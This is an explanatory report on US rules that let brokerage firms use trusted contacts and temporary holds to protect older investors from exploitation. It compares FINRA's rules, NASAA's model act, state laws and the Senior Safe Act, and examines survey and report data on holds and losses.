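Firms told FINRA in 2020 that they got the best response when they asked customers to name a trusted contact in the account-opening agreement, in a one-on-one conversation with a financial professional, or through a prompt when the customer phoned. The investor survey is consistent with this. Of those who had a contact, 65% said they named one while opening an account. Among investors who frequently traded through a person, 70% had a contact, compared with 39% of those who frequently traded on a website or app.

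That 31-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a conversation, because the groups overlap and differ in age. Four-fifths of investors under 35 trade on a mobile app, compared with only about a fifth of those aged 55 and over, and older investors may be more willing to name a contact however the firm asks. Still, a customer who deals only with an app may never have a natural occasion to discuss who should be called if something goes wrong, which could plausibly lead her to leave the contact field blank.

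In its 2022 notice, FINRA described firms that get an answer without a conversation by requiring customers to either name a trusted contact or explicitly decline in the account-opening agreement. Other firms gave their staff a script, added a reminder to the customer's web page, or set targets for collecting contacts and publicized each branch's results. FINRA called these practices useful but didn't publish response rates for them, so it is hard to say which ones a firm should adopt first.

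### Whether contacts prevent losses

The argument for naming a trusted contact is that the contact can sometimes check a story the broker can't. A customer might want to wire money because a caller has told her that her grandson is in jail. Her broker can ask questions but has no way to find the grandson. Her daughter, if she is the trusted contact, can call him at work. If he answers, the scam may be over within minutes, and the firm may never need to place a hold.

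A contact can also prevent mistaken holds. If the daughter says that her mother really is buying a flat and that the receiving account belongs to the lawyer handling the purchase, the firm has a good reason to send the wire that afternoon. The call is less useful when the family doesn't know the facts either. A son may never have heard of the woman his widowed father met online, but that is weak evidence about whether she is honest.

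The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that in nine out of ten cases the approach is to reach out to a trusted contact, and that the power to stop a payment is kept as a last resort. This is an anecdote, and Carlin and colleagues present it as one, without giving the number of cases, the period they cover or a definition of a case. It is also unclear from the remark whether the customers kept their money.

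The official's remark is hard to apply elsewhere for another reason. If only 42% of investors nationally have named a contact, firms could hardly use one in 90% of cases unless most of those cases involved customers who had. According to FINRA, Alabama is one of the states that let a firm call someone else when no contact is on file, so the official may have meant relatives in general, including people the customer never chose. In that case, the remark would support calling the family, but would only partly support asking customers to name someone in advance.

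The main published work offers little firmer evidence on trusted contacts alone. Carlin and colleagues' study of state laws measures the combined effect of letting firms call a contact and letting them hold a payment, so it can't show what the calls achieved alone. FINRA argued in January 2026 that wider adoption would bring "significantly more value to investor protection", but it didn't estimate the losses that contacts had prevented. When it listed successes from its helpline in 2020, including a customer saved from losing $200,000 to a scam about a supposed CIA lawsuit, it credited temporary holds.

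A simple comparison of customers with and without trusted contacts would probably overstate how much the contacts help. Customers who can name someone tend to be less socially isolated, and isolation is a leading risk factor for exploitation, so they might lose less money even if firms never called their contacts. A better test would be for a large online firm to strongly prompt a random half of its customers without contacts to name one, then compare confirmed fraud losses in the two halves over several years.

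Asking a customer to name a trusted contact may also help by giving the broker a reason to talk about scams. SIFMA and another commenter, Lara May & Associates, told FINRA that they had seen such conversations help. FINRA has separately cited a survey by DeLiema, Li and Mottola of 1,375 American and Canadian consumers who had reported a scam, which found that people who already knew about a type of fraud were less likely to lose money to it. This finding is a correlation and is not about trusted contacts, but it makes the commenters' impression more believable.

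Asking for a name and phone number takes very little effort, so even modest benefits would justify requiring firms to ask. But the evidence is too limited to support relying on the contact as a particular customer's main protection.

### When the call doesn't help

Often the firm has no trusted contact to call. Firms told FINRA that in such cases they had turned to a joint account holder, a person with a power of attorney, or the customer's lawyer or accountant. Some ask the customer whether a spouse or adult child could join a meeting about the account. These substitutes work for customers who have family, friends or professional advisers. A man who has outlived his wife and friends may have no one to name and no accountant either, and he is also the kind of customer a friendly scammer can most easily win over by phone.

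The contact on file may have died, changed her number or divorced the customer since being named. FINRA expects firms to ask for updates, but an update can itself be a warning sign. FINRA gives the example of an older customer who tells his broker to replace a close relative with someone the firm has never heard of. He may have a good reason, such as a quarrel with the relative, or he may be following a new companion's instructions. Firms must keep the old contact information for at least six years after a change, so staff can still see whom he removed.

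Some firms let customers name more than one trusted contact. This helps when one contact is abroad or doesn't answer the phone, or when a parent doesn't want to choose between her children.

The problem is harder when the contact agrees with the firm but the customer doesn't. A daughter may spend an evening explaining to her mother that a trading platform is fake, but if her mother still wants to send the money, the daughter has no authority to stop her. She can report her fears to adult protective services or ask a court to appoint a guardian, but both take time. The firm must still decide whether to place a hold, though it knows more than it did before the call. Customers' disbelief was a common reason for long holds, which suggests that warnings often fail.

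The trusted contact may have fallen for the same scam as the customer. If a wife names her husband as her contact and both believe in a fraudulent investment scheme, his assurance that everything is fine would make the firm less suspicious when it should be more suspicious.

### When the contact is the exploiter

The people customers are most likely to name as trusted contacts, such as children and close friends, can also exploit them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019) examines a random sample of 1,051 reports of suspected elder exploitation that financial firms filed with the Treasury between April 2013 and September 2017. It breaks down the losses by the victim's relationship to the suspect.

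| Suspect | Reports in which the older person lost money | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 75% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Anyone the victim knew | 79% | $50,200 | $23,200 |
| Family member | 82% | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Caregiver outside the family | 76% | $57,800 | $21,800 |
| Fiduciary | 88% | $83,600 | $33,800 |

A fiduciary is someone with legal authority to manage another person's money, such as the holder of a power of attorney. The categories overlap, because a son with a power of attorney counts as both a family member and a fiduciary. The loss amounts come only from reports in which the older person lost the whole sum, so they leave out cases where the firm stopped part of the theft.

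People known to the victim took about three times as much on average as strangers did. Fiduciaries took the most, which fits the earlier point about legal authority, but only about 7% of the reports involved one.

Carlin and colleagues, describing the same data, say that strangers appeared in 51% of the reports and family members in 36%. The 36% is more likely to be the share for everyone the victim knew, because the CFPB couldn't determine the relationship in about 14% of reports, and the three figures add up to about 100%.

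The mix of strangers and people the victim knew depended heavily on what kind of institution filed the report. Money transfer companies mostly reported scams by strangers. In reports from banks and credit unions, 66% of suspects were people the victim knew. The CFPB put brokerage firms in a small "other" group, so its figures don't show which pattern they follow. They probably resemble banks more than money transfer companies, since they hold savings and deal with the same families for years.

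Strangers lead by a much wider margin in a newer analysis by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). *Elder Financial Exploitation* covers 155,415 reports filed between June 2022 and June 2023 and classes about 80% of them as scams by strangers. The other 20% or so involved theft by someone the victim trusted, and in nearly 40% of those thefts the suspect was an adult child. These shares imply that adult children were the suspects in roughly 8% of all the reports.

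Scams also had the higher average amount in FinCEN's data, the reverse of the CFPB's finding. NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, a summary by the association of state credit union supervisors, gives FinCEN's averages as $129,483 for reports of scams and $98,863 for reports of theft by a trusted person. These figures aren't comparable with the CFPB's averages, which covered actual losses. FinCEN counted all the suspicious activity in a report, including failed attempts and sometimes the same money twice.

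It is plausible that scams by strangers have grown faster than theft within families. But FinCEN warned that its 80% figure might reflect what firms report rather than what happens, and that theft by trusted people probably goes underreported. A mother may not notice that her son is taking money, or may notice and decide not to get him into trouble. Securities and futures firms filed only 4% of the reports, so the split at brokerage firms could be quite different.

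Neither breakdown has a category for trusted contacts, so we can't tell from them how often a firm that called the trusted contact would have reached the person stealing from the customer. The risk is clearly not negligible. A son who is stealing from his mother and learns that the firm is suspicious can prepare her for its next call, tell her that the broker is trying to control her money, or persuade her to move the account elsewhere.

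The rules deal with this mainly by letting the firm stay silent. It doesn't have to call the contact before a hold, or notify a contact it suspects after one. That helps only if the firm suspects the right person. A broker who notices strange withdrawals but doesn't know who is behind them may, in good faith, call the son the customer named as the trusted contact, even though he could be the one responsible.

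He can reduce the danger by speaking to the customer alone first, and by asking the son open questions before revealing what the firm has noticed. If the customer has named two contacts, he can compare what they say. If the daughter has never heard of the care bills her brother describes, the firm has a good reason to look more closely.

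## The NASAA model act and the state laws built on it

FINRA's safe harbor protects a brokerage firm only from three of FINRA's own rules. State laws can also bar customers from suing over a hold, cover investment advisers as well as brokerage firms, and require firms to report suspected exploitation. Washington, Delaware and Missouri passed hold laws before NASAA, the state regulators' association, offered a template in 2016. Most states have since followed the template, often with changes that matter to the customer.

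### The early laws

Washington passed its law in 2010. The Revised Code of Washington's *Financial exploitation of vulnerable adults* lets a financial institution refuse to pay out money when it reasonably believes that someone may be exploiting a vulnerable adult. According to a summary by the Washington State Legislature (2010), brokerage firms and investment advisers count as financial institutions, so the law covers both banks and brokers. The refusal can last five business days, or ten if the payment involves the sale of a security, unless a court extends it. The institution must report the incident to adult protective services and the local police.

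The law also covers the suspect's own account, while Rule 2165 covers only the protected customer's accounts. If a caregiver has already moved a man's savings into her account at the same bank, the bank can refuse her next withdrawal.

Washington's law gives an institution immunity from criminal, civil and administrative liability whether it holds a payment or sends it, as long as it decides in good faith. A manager who can't tell whether a customer's story is true therefore has little legal reason to favor either choice.

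Delaware followed in 2014. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 417* named banks and credit unions but not brokerage firms. A bank could hold a transaction for ten business days after reporting its suspicion. It could add another 30 if an investigating agency asked, or if it had heard nothing from the state's health or justice departments. In Washington, the hold would have expired if the agency had not responded.

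The Missouri General Assembly's *House Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 244* (2015) was narrower. It applied only to brokerage firms and let them refuse a payment for ten business days. It also set a higher threshold, since the firm had to believe that the payment "will result" in exploitation. Reporting a suspicion was optional, but a firm that refused a payment had to notify the state's securities commissioner and its health department within three business days.

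### What the model act requires

NASAA published a draft of its model act in September 2015, took comments for a month, and adopted the act on January 22, 2016. The draft covered everyone aged 60 and over and allowed an initial delay of 10 business days. NASAA (2025) explains in its commentary that it raised the age to 65 to match FINRA's proposal and a bill in Congress, and raised the delay to 15 business days to give firms more time to investigate. A model act has no legal force until a state adopts it, usually as a statute. Vermont and Oklahoma adopted NASAA's act by regulation instead.

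Suppose the aunt from the earlier example lives in a state that enacted the NASAA (2016) model act without changes. On a Monday, her nephew uses his power of attorney to request a $60,000 wire to his own account, and her broker reasonably believes he is exploiting her.

The broker must promptly notify adult protective services and the state securities regulator, even if the firm never delays the payment. He has this duty personally, as an adviser or a compliance officer would. Some commenters wanted senior staff to make the reports, but NASAA kept the duty on individual brokers and advisers because they often know the customer better than anyone else at the firm.

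Trade groups asked NASAA to make reporting optional. Consumer advocates and adult protective services professionals wanted it to be mandatory, and NASAA agreed with them because so many cases go unreported and agencies can prevent more harm if they learn of exploitation early. The reasonable belief standard may limit groundless reports less than NASAA expected, because the duty begins when a broker reasonably believes that exploitation "may have occurred", which is a fairly low bar. Brokers also have an incentive to report when in doubt, since they risk breaking the law by staying silent but are immune if they report carefully and turn out to be wrong.

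The broker may also tell anyone the aunt has designated, such as her daughter, unless he suspects that person. But the act doesn't require firms to ask customers to designate anyone. That requirement comes from FINRA's Rule 4512, which doesn't apply to firms that are only investment advisers.

The firm may delay the wire if, after beginning an internal review, it reasonably believes the payment may result in exploitation. By Wednesday, it must notify both agencies and write to everyone authorized on the account except the nephew. By the following Wednesday, seven business days after the request, it must report the results of its review to the agencies.

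These deadlines run from the nephew's request, while FINRA's two-day deadline for notice runs from the hold. If the firm received the request on Monday and placed the hold on Wednesday, the model act would require notice by Wednesday and FINRA would require it by Friday.

The delay ends after 15 business days, or sooner if the firm decides that the payment is safe. Either agency can ask the firm to extend it to 25 business days, and only a court can extend it further. NASAA declined to allow a longer delay because consumer advocates had warned that it could cause bounced checks and missed bills. FINRA's original rule also limited the delay to 25 business days, but it let the firm add the last ten based on its own review.

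The act makes the firm and its staff immune from civil and administrative liability for the report, the call to the daughter and the delay, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care. The aunt therefore couldn't win damages for a careful but mistaken delay, though she could still sue over a careless one. The immunity doesn't cover criminal charges. NASAA considered extending it to them, but neither its committee nor the commenters could think of a case in which a report or a delay would be a crime.

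The act also gives no immunity for a decision to pay, so a firm that investigates, believes the nephew and sends the wire has no special protection if he turns out to be a thief. This gives a cautious firm a reason to delay in doubtful cases, although having to report its findings to two agencies within seven business days is a reason not to.

Finally, the firm must give adult protective services and law enforcement any relevant records they request, such as a list of the aunt's past withdrawals. NASAA included this duty because the agencies often struggle to get records from financial firms quickly. The model act makes reports and records compulsory but leaves holds and calls to trusted contacts optional, so Carlin and colleagues are only partly right when they call it permissive and write that it created no obligation to act.

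### The model act beside FINRA's rules

| | FINRA Rules 2165 and 4512 | NASAA model act |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Brokerage firms | Brokerage firms and investment advisers |
| Reports to an outside authority | Optional for the first 25 business days, then a condition of holding longer | Required on reasonable belief, with or without a hold |
| Longest hold on the firm's own decision | 55 business days | 15 business days |
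| Longest hold at an agency's request | No fixed limit | 25 business days |
| What the firm can hold | Disbursements and transactions | Disbursements only |
| Asking customers for a trusted contact | Required | Not required |
| Liability removed | Charges under three FINRA rules | Civil and administrative liability for reports, calls and delays |

The model act's reporting duty supplies the early outside check that FINRA declined to require.

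A report protects the customer only if somebody acts on it. When NASAA reviewed the state laws in 2020 and 2021, firms complained that they often heard nothing back after making the required reports, so they didn't know whether anyone was helping the customer or whether to lift the hold. NASAA suggested that agencies follow up with firms even when they can't discuss an investigation. State regulators were split over whether to lengthen the hold.

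### How the states changed the template

Carlin and colleagues found that most adopting states covered both brokerage firms and investment advisers, as the model act does. Five states (Delaware, Kentucky, Texas, Virginia and Washington) covered all financial institutions, while Missouri and Rhode Island covered only brokerage firms. Missouri has since added investment advisers.

Delaware covers banks and brokerage firms under separate laws. It had added securities firms to its 2014 bank law, but the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 332* (2018) moved them into a new section based on the model act. According to the law firm Bressler, the old law covered advisers registered with the SEC, but the new one applies only to brokerage firms and state-registered advisers. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Delay of disbursements* also refers only to state investment advisers. Large advisers generally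 register with the SEC, so this wording may leave out the firms that manage the most money.

Some states have also departed from NASAA by letting firms delay trades. NASAA rejected these transaction holds in 2016, partly because they might conflict with federal rules on executing orders. By 2020, FINRA counted 16 states that allowed them, with about half the US population, and NASAA listed 21 in August 2022. States that allow only disbursement holds argue that a trade inside the account doesn't give the customer's assets to anyone else, and that a retired customer may never recover from a fall in prices during the delay. States that allow transaction holds told NASAA that firms rarely use them, and that investigators had confirmed exploitation in every reported case. NASAA doesn't give the number of cases, so this is weak evidence about how often such holds would be mistaken if firms used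 them more.

Missouri has allowed transaction holds since August 2020. Under the current text of the law, published by FindLaw, a firm can still refuse a disbursement or transaction on its own for only ten business days. The securities commissioner or the head of the health department can then extend the refusal for as long as the customer needs protection, but the agency must review its order every 30 days.

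The Missouri firm must also write to the customer within two business days. The letter must name the person who refused her request and give the contact details of the state's investor protection hotline, so a competent 70-year-old who thinks the firm has made a mistake knows whom to call outside it. Neither FINRA's rule nor the model act requires these details, and adding them would be an easy improvement to both.

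Florida's law, *Fla. Stat. 517.34*, also covers transactions. A firm that places a delay fills in a short form for the state regulator, which includes the customer's age and zip code and a yes-or-no question about whether funds are currently at risk. The form must carry a warning that the regulator can discipline anyone who knowingly and willfully misrepresents the facts on it. This gives the regulator some protection against invented suspicions without requiring a long report from the firm.

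Some firms told NASAA they wanted to call anyone "reasonably associated" with the account, as states such as Alabama and Arkansas already allow. Missouri's 2015 act instead lists the people a firm may tell, including a spouse, child, parent, sibling, guardian or holder of a power of attorney.

NASAA's narrower rule lets customers choose whom the firm may contact and gives firms a reason to discuss that choice with them before anything goes wrong. But it does little for a widower who named no trusted contact. The broader laws would let the firm call his sister, though he may have left her out on purpose. Missouri's act reduces that risk by requiring the firm to notify the state agencies before it tells a relative, so the authorities already know about the case if the relative turns out to be the exploiter. However, it lacks the model act's explicit ban on telling a suspect.

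The protected age varies too. Missouri's law starts at 60. *Maine bill allows firms to delay transactions to protect older clients* (InvestmentNews, 2025) describes a bill that lets banks and credit unions delay payments by customers aged 62 or over.

### How many states have adopted it

NASAA (2018) counted 13 adopting states in November 2017, and NASAA's count had reached 25 jurisdictions by early 2020. Carlin and colleagues found 30 states by the end of 2020: 27 that had passed laws since 2016, plus Washington, Delaware and Missouri.

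The number of states with these laws appears to be 43, although NASAA's September 2025 total implies 38. NASAA counts 35 states, plus Washington, Missouri and Nevada, whose laws are older than the model act. But the year-by-year list in the same document has 40 states besides those three. It has 35 through the end of 2021, followed by Connecticut, Georgia and Wyoming in 2023, Kansas in 2024 and Idaho in 2025. NASAA probably added these five without updating the total.

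The seven states missing from the list are Illinois, Massachusetts, New York, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Dakota and Wisconsin. Some may have related laws that NASAA doesn't count as versions of its act.

Counts also differ because sources use different criteria. Law360's *State protections for vulnerable investors advance in 2019* (2019) reported 27 states that December, slightly more than NASAA did a few weeks later. Both figures included laws similar to the model act, but NASAA counted only those adopted since its 2016 vote, so older laws may explain some of the gap. FINRA's 2020 figure of 31 covered states with any form of hold law for brokerage firms or advisers. NASAA includes states that adopted only part of the act, and it describes some early laws, such as those of Montana and Tennessee, as protecting voluntary reports rather than making reports mandatory. It also counts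 Puerto Rico separately as a territory.

Dates cause smaller differences in the count. Michigan's law is Act 344 of 2020, but NASAA lists it under 2021. Idaho may have passed two laws in 2025, since NASAA cites House Bill 323 while Idaho Business Review's *New law empowers Idaho financial institutions to intervene in suspicious activity* (2025) describes House Bill 182. The national total matters less to a customer than whether her state's law covers her kind of firm and the payment or trade in question.

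### The Senior Safe Act

Congress passed the Senior Safe Act in May 2018 to make reporting exploitation safer nationwide. The act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Immunity from suit for disclosure of financial exploitation of senior citizens*, covers banks, credit unions, insurers, investment advisers and brokerage firms. It protects brokers and compliance officers from liability for reporting the suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to a regulator, the police or adult protective services, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care.

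The protection applies only if the person who reports has been trained to spot and report exploitation. For the firm to be immune as well, other staff who regularly deal with older customers or review their transactions must also have been trained. Read literally, the act could deny a firm immunity because of one untrained employee, although it gives firms up to a year to train new staff.

The act neither requires anyone to report nor authorizes anyone to hold a payment. Its immunity covers only the disclosure. If a firm in a state without a hold law reports the nephew to the police and also delays his wire for three weeks, the act would protect the firm against a claim that it wrongly disclosed the aunt's finances, but not against a claim over the delay.

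The federal act overrides state law only where the federal immunity is stronger. It therefore matters most in states with weak protection for reports, and for banks and insurers that a state's version of the model act doesn't cover. It doesn't cover impaired adults under 65, whom the model act includes if the state's adult protective services law applies to them.

Congress has also considered a federal law on delays. The House of Representatives passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act on June 25, 2026, according to Webull's *New Federal Bill Would Protect Against Elder Financial Fraud* (2026). The bill would let firms delay redemptions, in which investors cash in securities such as fund shares, for up to 15 days, and possibly for ten more. After the House vote, it still needed approval from the Senate and the president.

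### When the state's limit differs from FINRA's

A brokerage firm can face two time limits on holding the same payment. Suppose a 74-year-old woman in Delaware asks her firm to wire $80,000 to a man she met online and has never seen. The firm reasonably believes he is deceiving her and places a hold.

Delaware's current law, in FindLaw's text as of January 2026, allows a delay of up to ten business days. The firm must notify the state securities regulator and the health department within two business days of the delay. The limit rises to 40 business days if the regulator asks for more time or if the firm has heard from neither agency. Notifying them also meets FINRA's condition for holding the money beyond 25 business days, as long as the firm's review still supports its belief about financial exploitation.

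| Business days since the hold began | FINRA's safe harbor | Delaware's immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Applies | Applies |
| 11–15 | Applies | Applies only if the regulator asks for more time or neither agency has replied |
| 16–40 | Applies if the firm's review supports its belief | Same condition as for days 11–15 |
| 41–55 | Applies if the review still supports the belief | Applies only if the regulator or a court extends the delay |

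If neither agency replies, the firm has both protections for eight weeks. But suppose a caseworker phones on day six to say that the report has arrived but nobody has had time to read it. The section doesn't define what kind of reply counts, so this call may count, and the delay may then expire on day ten. The firm should therefore ask the regulator to request an extension before that day.

If the firm gets no extension and holds the money until day 20, FINRA still won't charge it with misusing the customer's funds. But the customer could sue over the last ten days, because the state immunity has run out by then. A firm that wants both protections has to follow the shorter limit, even if FINRA raises its maximum to 145 business days, as it has proposed.

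A state limit longer than FINRA's maximum causes less trouble, because FINRA's rule lets a state agency extend a hold beyond that maximum. If Missouri's securities commissioner orders a firm to hold a payment for six months, for example, the rule allows it.

The two sets of rules can also differ on what the firm may hold. If the woman in Delaware must sell shares to raise the $80,000, FINRA's safe harbor covers a hold on the sale, but Delaware's law covers only a hold on the wire. A firm that stops the sale has no state immunity if the shares then fall. If it allows the sale and holds only the cash, it has both protections, but she may owe tax on the gain even if the money is never wired.

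## How often firms place holds, and how long they last

No regulator or trade association appears to publish a national count of holds. The best evidence is still FINRA's anonymous survey of its member firms in early 2020. It suggests that most large firms had used the rule by then and few small ones had, but FINRA did not publish how many payments firms stopped. FINRA relied on the survey in January 2026 when it proposed holds of up to 145 business days.

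### How many firms had placed a hold

FINRA ran the survey partly to check what it had heard from commenters and advisory committees during a review of its rules for older investors. Of its roughly 3,500 members, 238 (about 7%) replied. Firms could skip questions, and about 190 answered each main question. FINRA reports the number of firms that had placed a hold under Rule 2165 only in the endnotes to its notice on the results.

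| Group | Firms |
|---|---|
| Members at the time | About 3,500 |
| Replied to the survey | 238 |
| Answered a typical main question | About 190 |
| Had placed a hold under Rule 2165 | 31 |
| Had a case that outlasted 25 business days | 17 |
| Put the average for such cases at 51 to 100 days | About 10 |

About 16% of the firms that answered had placed a hold. The share was 84% among large firms (those with at least 500 registered brokers) and 6% among the rest. Only 24 respondents identified themselves as large, so about 20 of the 31 firms that had placed a hold were large.

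The 16% figure probably understates how common holds were among firms with retail customers. FINRA surveyed every member, including firms that trade only for institutions and so have no older customers to protect. FINRA counted at least 1,135 members that served retail investors at the end of 2024. But firms interested in holds were probably more likely to reply, which would push the figure up. Large firms replied at two or three times the rate of small ones.

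A small firm can also go a long time without a serious case. If it has 300 older customers and one in a thousand needs a hold each year, it would place one about every three years on average. Such a firm could have had good procedures in early 2020 but never have used them.

Many more firms had staff dedicated to senior investors' issues than had placed a hold. Of the 238 respondents, 105 had such staff, most often two to five people. Those staff presumably resolve many concerns by talking to the customer or phoning a trusted contact.

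The only published figure on how often firms place holds is for trades, not payments. Rule 2165 did not yet cover trades in 2020, but about a quarter of respondents had customer agreements that let them pause a trade when they suspected exploitation. Roughly half of those firms, 22 in all, had done so, most of them no more than ten times a year on average. FINRA didn't give the numbers for the rest, and one very large firm could have placed more holds than all the others together. Holds on payments may also have been more common, since most scams end with a request to send money.

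### How long the cases took

Among the firms that had placed holds, about 53% had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days, the limit at the time. The endnotes give 17 of 31 firms, which is 55%. Perhaps 32 firms answered this question, since 17 of 32 is 53%.

FINRA then asked firms with such overruns how long those cases took on average. About 35% chose 26 to 50 days and 59% chose 51 to 100. If all 17 firms answered, those percentages represent six and ten firms. The remaining firm may have had an average above 100 days, though FINRA doesn't mention it.

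All these percentages are shares of firms, which can be very different from shares of holds. Suppose nine firms place two holds each, one of which overruns, and a tenth firm places 500 holds, five of which overrun. All ten firms have had an overrun, but only 14 of the 518 holds overran, or less than 3%. The true share could also be much higher, but nobody outside the firms can tell without the number of holds at each firm.

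FINRA has not always been clear about which firms its percentages describe. It first attributed the 53% to "survey respondents" in general, and only later in the same notice limited it to firms that had placed a hold. In January 2026, FINRA repeated the figure without that limit and used the survey to estimate that about 28% of member firms face cases lasting more than 50 days. The published percentages give a slightly higher answer:

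0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31

FINRA doesn't explain how it got 28%. The underlying counts, 10 firms out of 31, give about 32%, but the difference is small. A larger problem is that the percentage covers only the few firms that had placed holds. Ten firms are only about 5% of the roughly 190 that answered a typical question.

FINRA also inferred that most matters end within 55 business days, the current limit. That may well be true, but the survey can't establish it because the published results describe firms, not individual matters.

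The unit is also uncertain. FINRA reported the durations in "days" in 2020 and again in its *Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 2165 (Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults)* (2021), but when it quoted the 2020 sentence in 2026, it changed "days" to "business days". The question probably meant business days. The limit of 25 business days equals 35 calendar days, so a case that took 30 calendar days would not have exceeded it, and a range starting at 26 makes sense only in business days. But some firms may have answered in calendar days.

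If the range of 51 to 100 days means calendar days, it equals about 7 to 14 weeks, and many of the slow cases would fit within the current 11-week limit. If it means business days, it equals about 10 to 20 weeks, and most of those cases would exceed the limit.

Even if the unit were settled, we couldn't tell from the survey how long customers waited for their money. FINRA asked how long it took to resolve a *matter*, which can continue after a hold ends. When a case reached day 26 in 2019, a state agency might have extended the hold, or the firm might have relied on its customer agreement or sent the payment while the investigation went on. FINRA didn't report how often each of these happened.

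The survey also predates the current limit of 55 business days, so it can't show how many cases have outlasted that limit. That number would be more useful for deciding whether firms need longer. In its comments on FINRA's 2026 proposal, NASAA (2026) asked FINRA to publish empirical data supporting the extension, or to identify what FINRA was relying on besides commenters' views.

### Why cases run long

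According to FINRA, the most common reason firms gave for an overrun was that a state agency or a court was still considering the matter. Other common reasons were that the customer didn't answer the firm's inquiries or didn't believe anyone was exploiting them. FINRA gave no percentages.

Firms told FINRA before the 2026 proposal that many agency investigations were still open when the 55 business days ran out, and that agencies sometimes didn't answer requests for an update. The National Adult Protective Services Association reported that some cases stay open for more than a year. SIFMA (2026) called the agencies "under-resourced" and thought that asking them for updates every 30 days would be too disruptive.

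A customer's disbelief can also cause delay. The Alabama Securities Commission's *FY 2024-2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an older woman who thought she had won a large sweepstakes prize and had to pay taxes and fees to collect it. The commission, the local police and the state's Department of Human Resources all tried to tell her that it was a scam, but she kept sending money and at one point put her debit card in a box to mail to the scammer. She was paying with cash and gift cards, so a hold at a brokerage firm would not have stopped those payments. But her case suggests why a firm can spend 25 business days explaining a fraud to a customer without convincing them.

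A longer hold may still protect such a customer, because the scammer might give up or a relative might convince her that it's a scam. But it might only postpone the loss. FINRA's figures don't separate customers who eventually changed their minds from those who took the money as soon as the firm released it.

### What the states count

State securities regulators publish newer numbers, but these count reports of suspected exploitation, not holds. NASAA (2025) gathered figures from regulators in 49 states and territories, who received about 500 reports under the model act and similar laws in 2017 and more than 6,500 in 2024. The 2024 total was 52% higher than in 2023 and nearly six times the 2020 total, which implies about 1,100 reports in 2020.

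Part of that thirteenfold rise came from new laws. NASAA counted 13 adopting states in late 2017 and now counts 43 states and territories with the act or a similar law. Dividing the reports by those totals gives about 38 per jurisdiction in 2017 and 150 in 2024, a fourfold increase. This is a rough calculation because the states differ greatly in size and some of the laws were new in both years. The remaining increase could reflect more fraud, better training, or quicker reporting by brokers. NASAA treats it as a sign that older people remain targets, but we can't separate these causes using the report counts alone.

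The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of holds. Brokers must report even when the firm delays nothing, so many reports may involve no hold. In one Alabama case, an older man moved $300,000 from his investment account to his bank account to buy cryptocurrency, then asked for another $110,000 to pay "fees" on his supposed profits. A financial institution reported his case to the commission, whose staff met him and found that the trading platform was fake. The commission doesn't mention in its account whether anyone held the $110,000, and a count of reports would include his case either way.

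Alabama received 559 reports of possible exploitation in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, but gave no separate total for holds. That equals more than 8% of the national figure for 2024, though the state has only about 1.5% of the US population. Alabamians are unlikely to suffer five times as much exploitation as other Americans. The state may collect more reports or count them more broadly, because it has two officers who handle them and a second law that covers banks, and it also hears from victims' relatives.

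States also seem to differ in what they call an investigation. Nationally, regulators opened 1,290 investigations from the 6,500 reports, or about one for every five. NASAA explains that many reports concern wills, trusts or consumer sales, which securities regulators have no power to investigate, so the regulators refer those reports to adult protective services or another agency. Alabama, however, lists 559 reports and 559 exploitation investigations. Some regulators may open a file for every report, while others may do so only after deciding that the case is within their authority.

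The growth in reports may have lengthened holds. When FINRA's survey found that agencies were the main cause of overruns, state securities regulators were receiving about 1,100 reports a year. They now receive about six times as many, and NASAA has said its members are stretching their resources and need more funding. Unless staffing has grown nearly as fast as reports, a firm that asks for help today probably waits longer than it would have in 2020, so the survey probably understates current delays.

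### Where a national count could come from

Firms and state agencies already have most of the information needed for a proper count. FINRA can demand firms' records of their holds, so it could ask a random sample of its retail firms for every hold they placed in one year. It would probably want to include all the largest firms, since they seem to place most holds.

For each hold, the useful facts would be:

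- the dates on which it began and ended
- the amount, and whether it was a payment or a trade
- whether an agency replied, and when
- whether the firm paid, the customer withdrew the request, or an authority stepped in
- whether anyone later confirmed exploitation

The last two matter most because they would show how often firms are wrong, which no published figure does. Some cases would remain doubtful because a customer who is tired of waiting may withdraw a legitimate request.

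State regulators could produce a partial count with less effort. Where state law has kept the model act's notice duties, firms already tell the regulator about every delay, so the regulator could count delays from its own files. NASAA could also ask how many reports came with a delay in its yearly survey of members. It added questions to that survey in 2025 about "pig butchering", a scam in which a fraudster befriends a victim before proposing a fake investment. The answers would miss states without a hold law, and perhaps holds that firms place under their customer agreements, so FINRA's records would still be the better source.

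### Losses averted, and the costs of waiting

FINRA's evidence that holds work consists mainly of individual cases. In a report on the first five years of its helpline for older investors, it described holds that prevented four losses:

| Type of exploitation | Loss prevented |
|---|---|
| Scam about a supposed CIA lawsuit | $200,000 |
| Romance scam | $60,000 |
| Theft by a brother-in-law | $50,000 |
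| Lottery scam | $10,000 |

The $200,000 was about two-thirds of the customer's account, and few retired people could replace a loss like that. The brother-in-law's case shows that holds can protect customers from relatives as well as strangers. But FINRA chose these four cases as examples of success, and they total only $320,000, so they show that a hold can save someone's money but not how often it does.

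In a more recent case from Alabama, a woman believed she was in an online relationship with a famous actor and had sent him thousands of dollars in gift cards. With her bank accounts empty, she asked her financial firm for $800 to fly to Los Angeles and meet him. She then told the firm that someone calling himself Elon Musk had offered her a management job at $10,000 a month, and she asked to cash in all her accounts, worth nearly $130,000. The firm refused, restricted payments from the accounts and called her trusted contact. The commission doesn't report how long the restriction lasted or whether she accepted that she had been deceived.

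This was an excellent use of a hold, but it came late. She had already lost the money in her bank accounts, which the firm may not have been able to see.

NASAA and the Alabama Securities Commission both credit the state laws with keeping millions of dollars from fraudsters. Neither explains how it reached that figure. Adding up every payment that firms held would overstate the amount, since some of those payments were legitimate and some customers will have sent the money later by another route.

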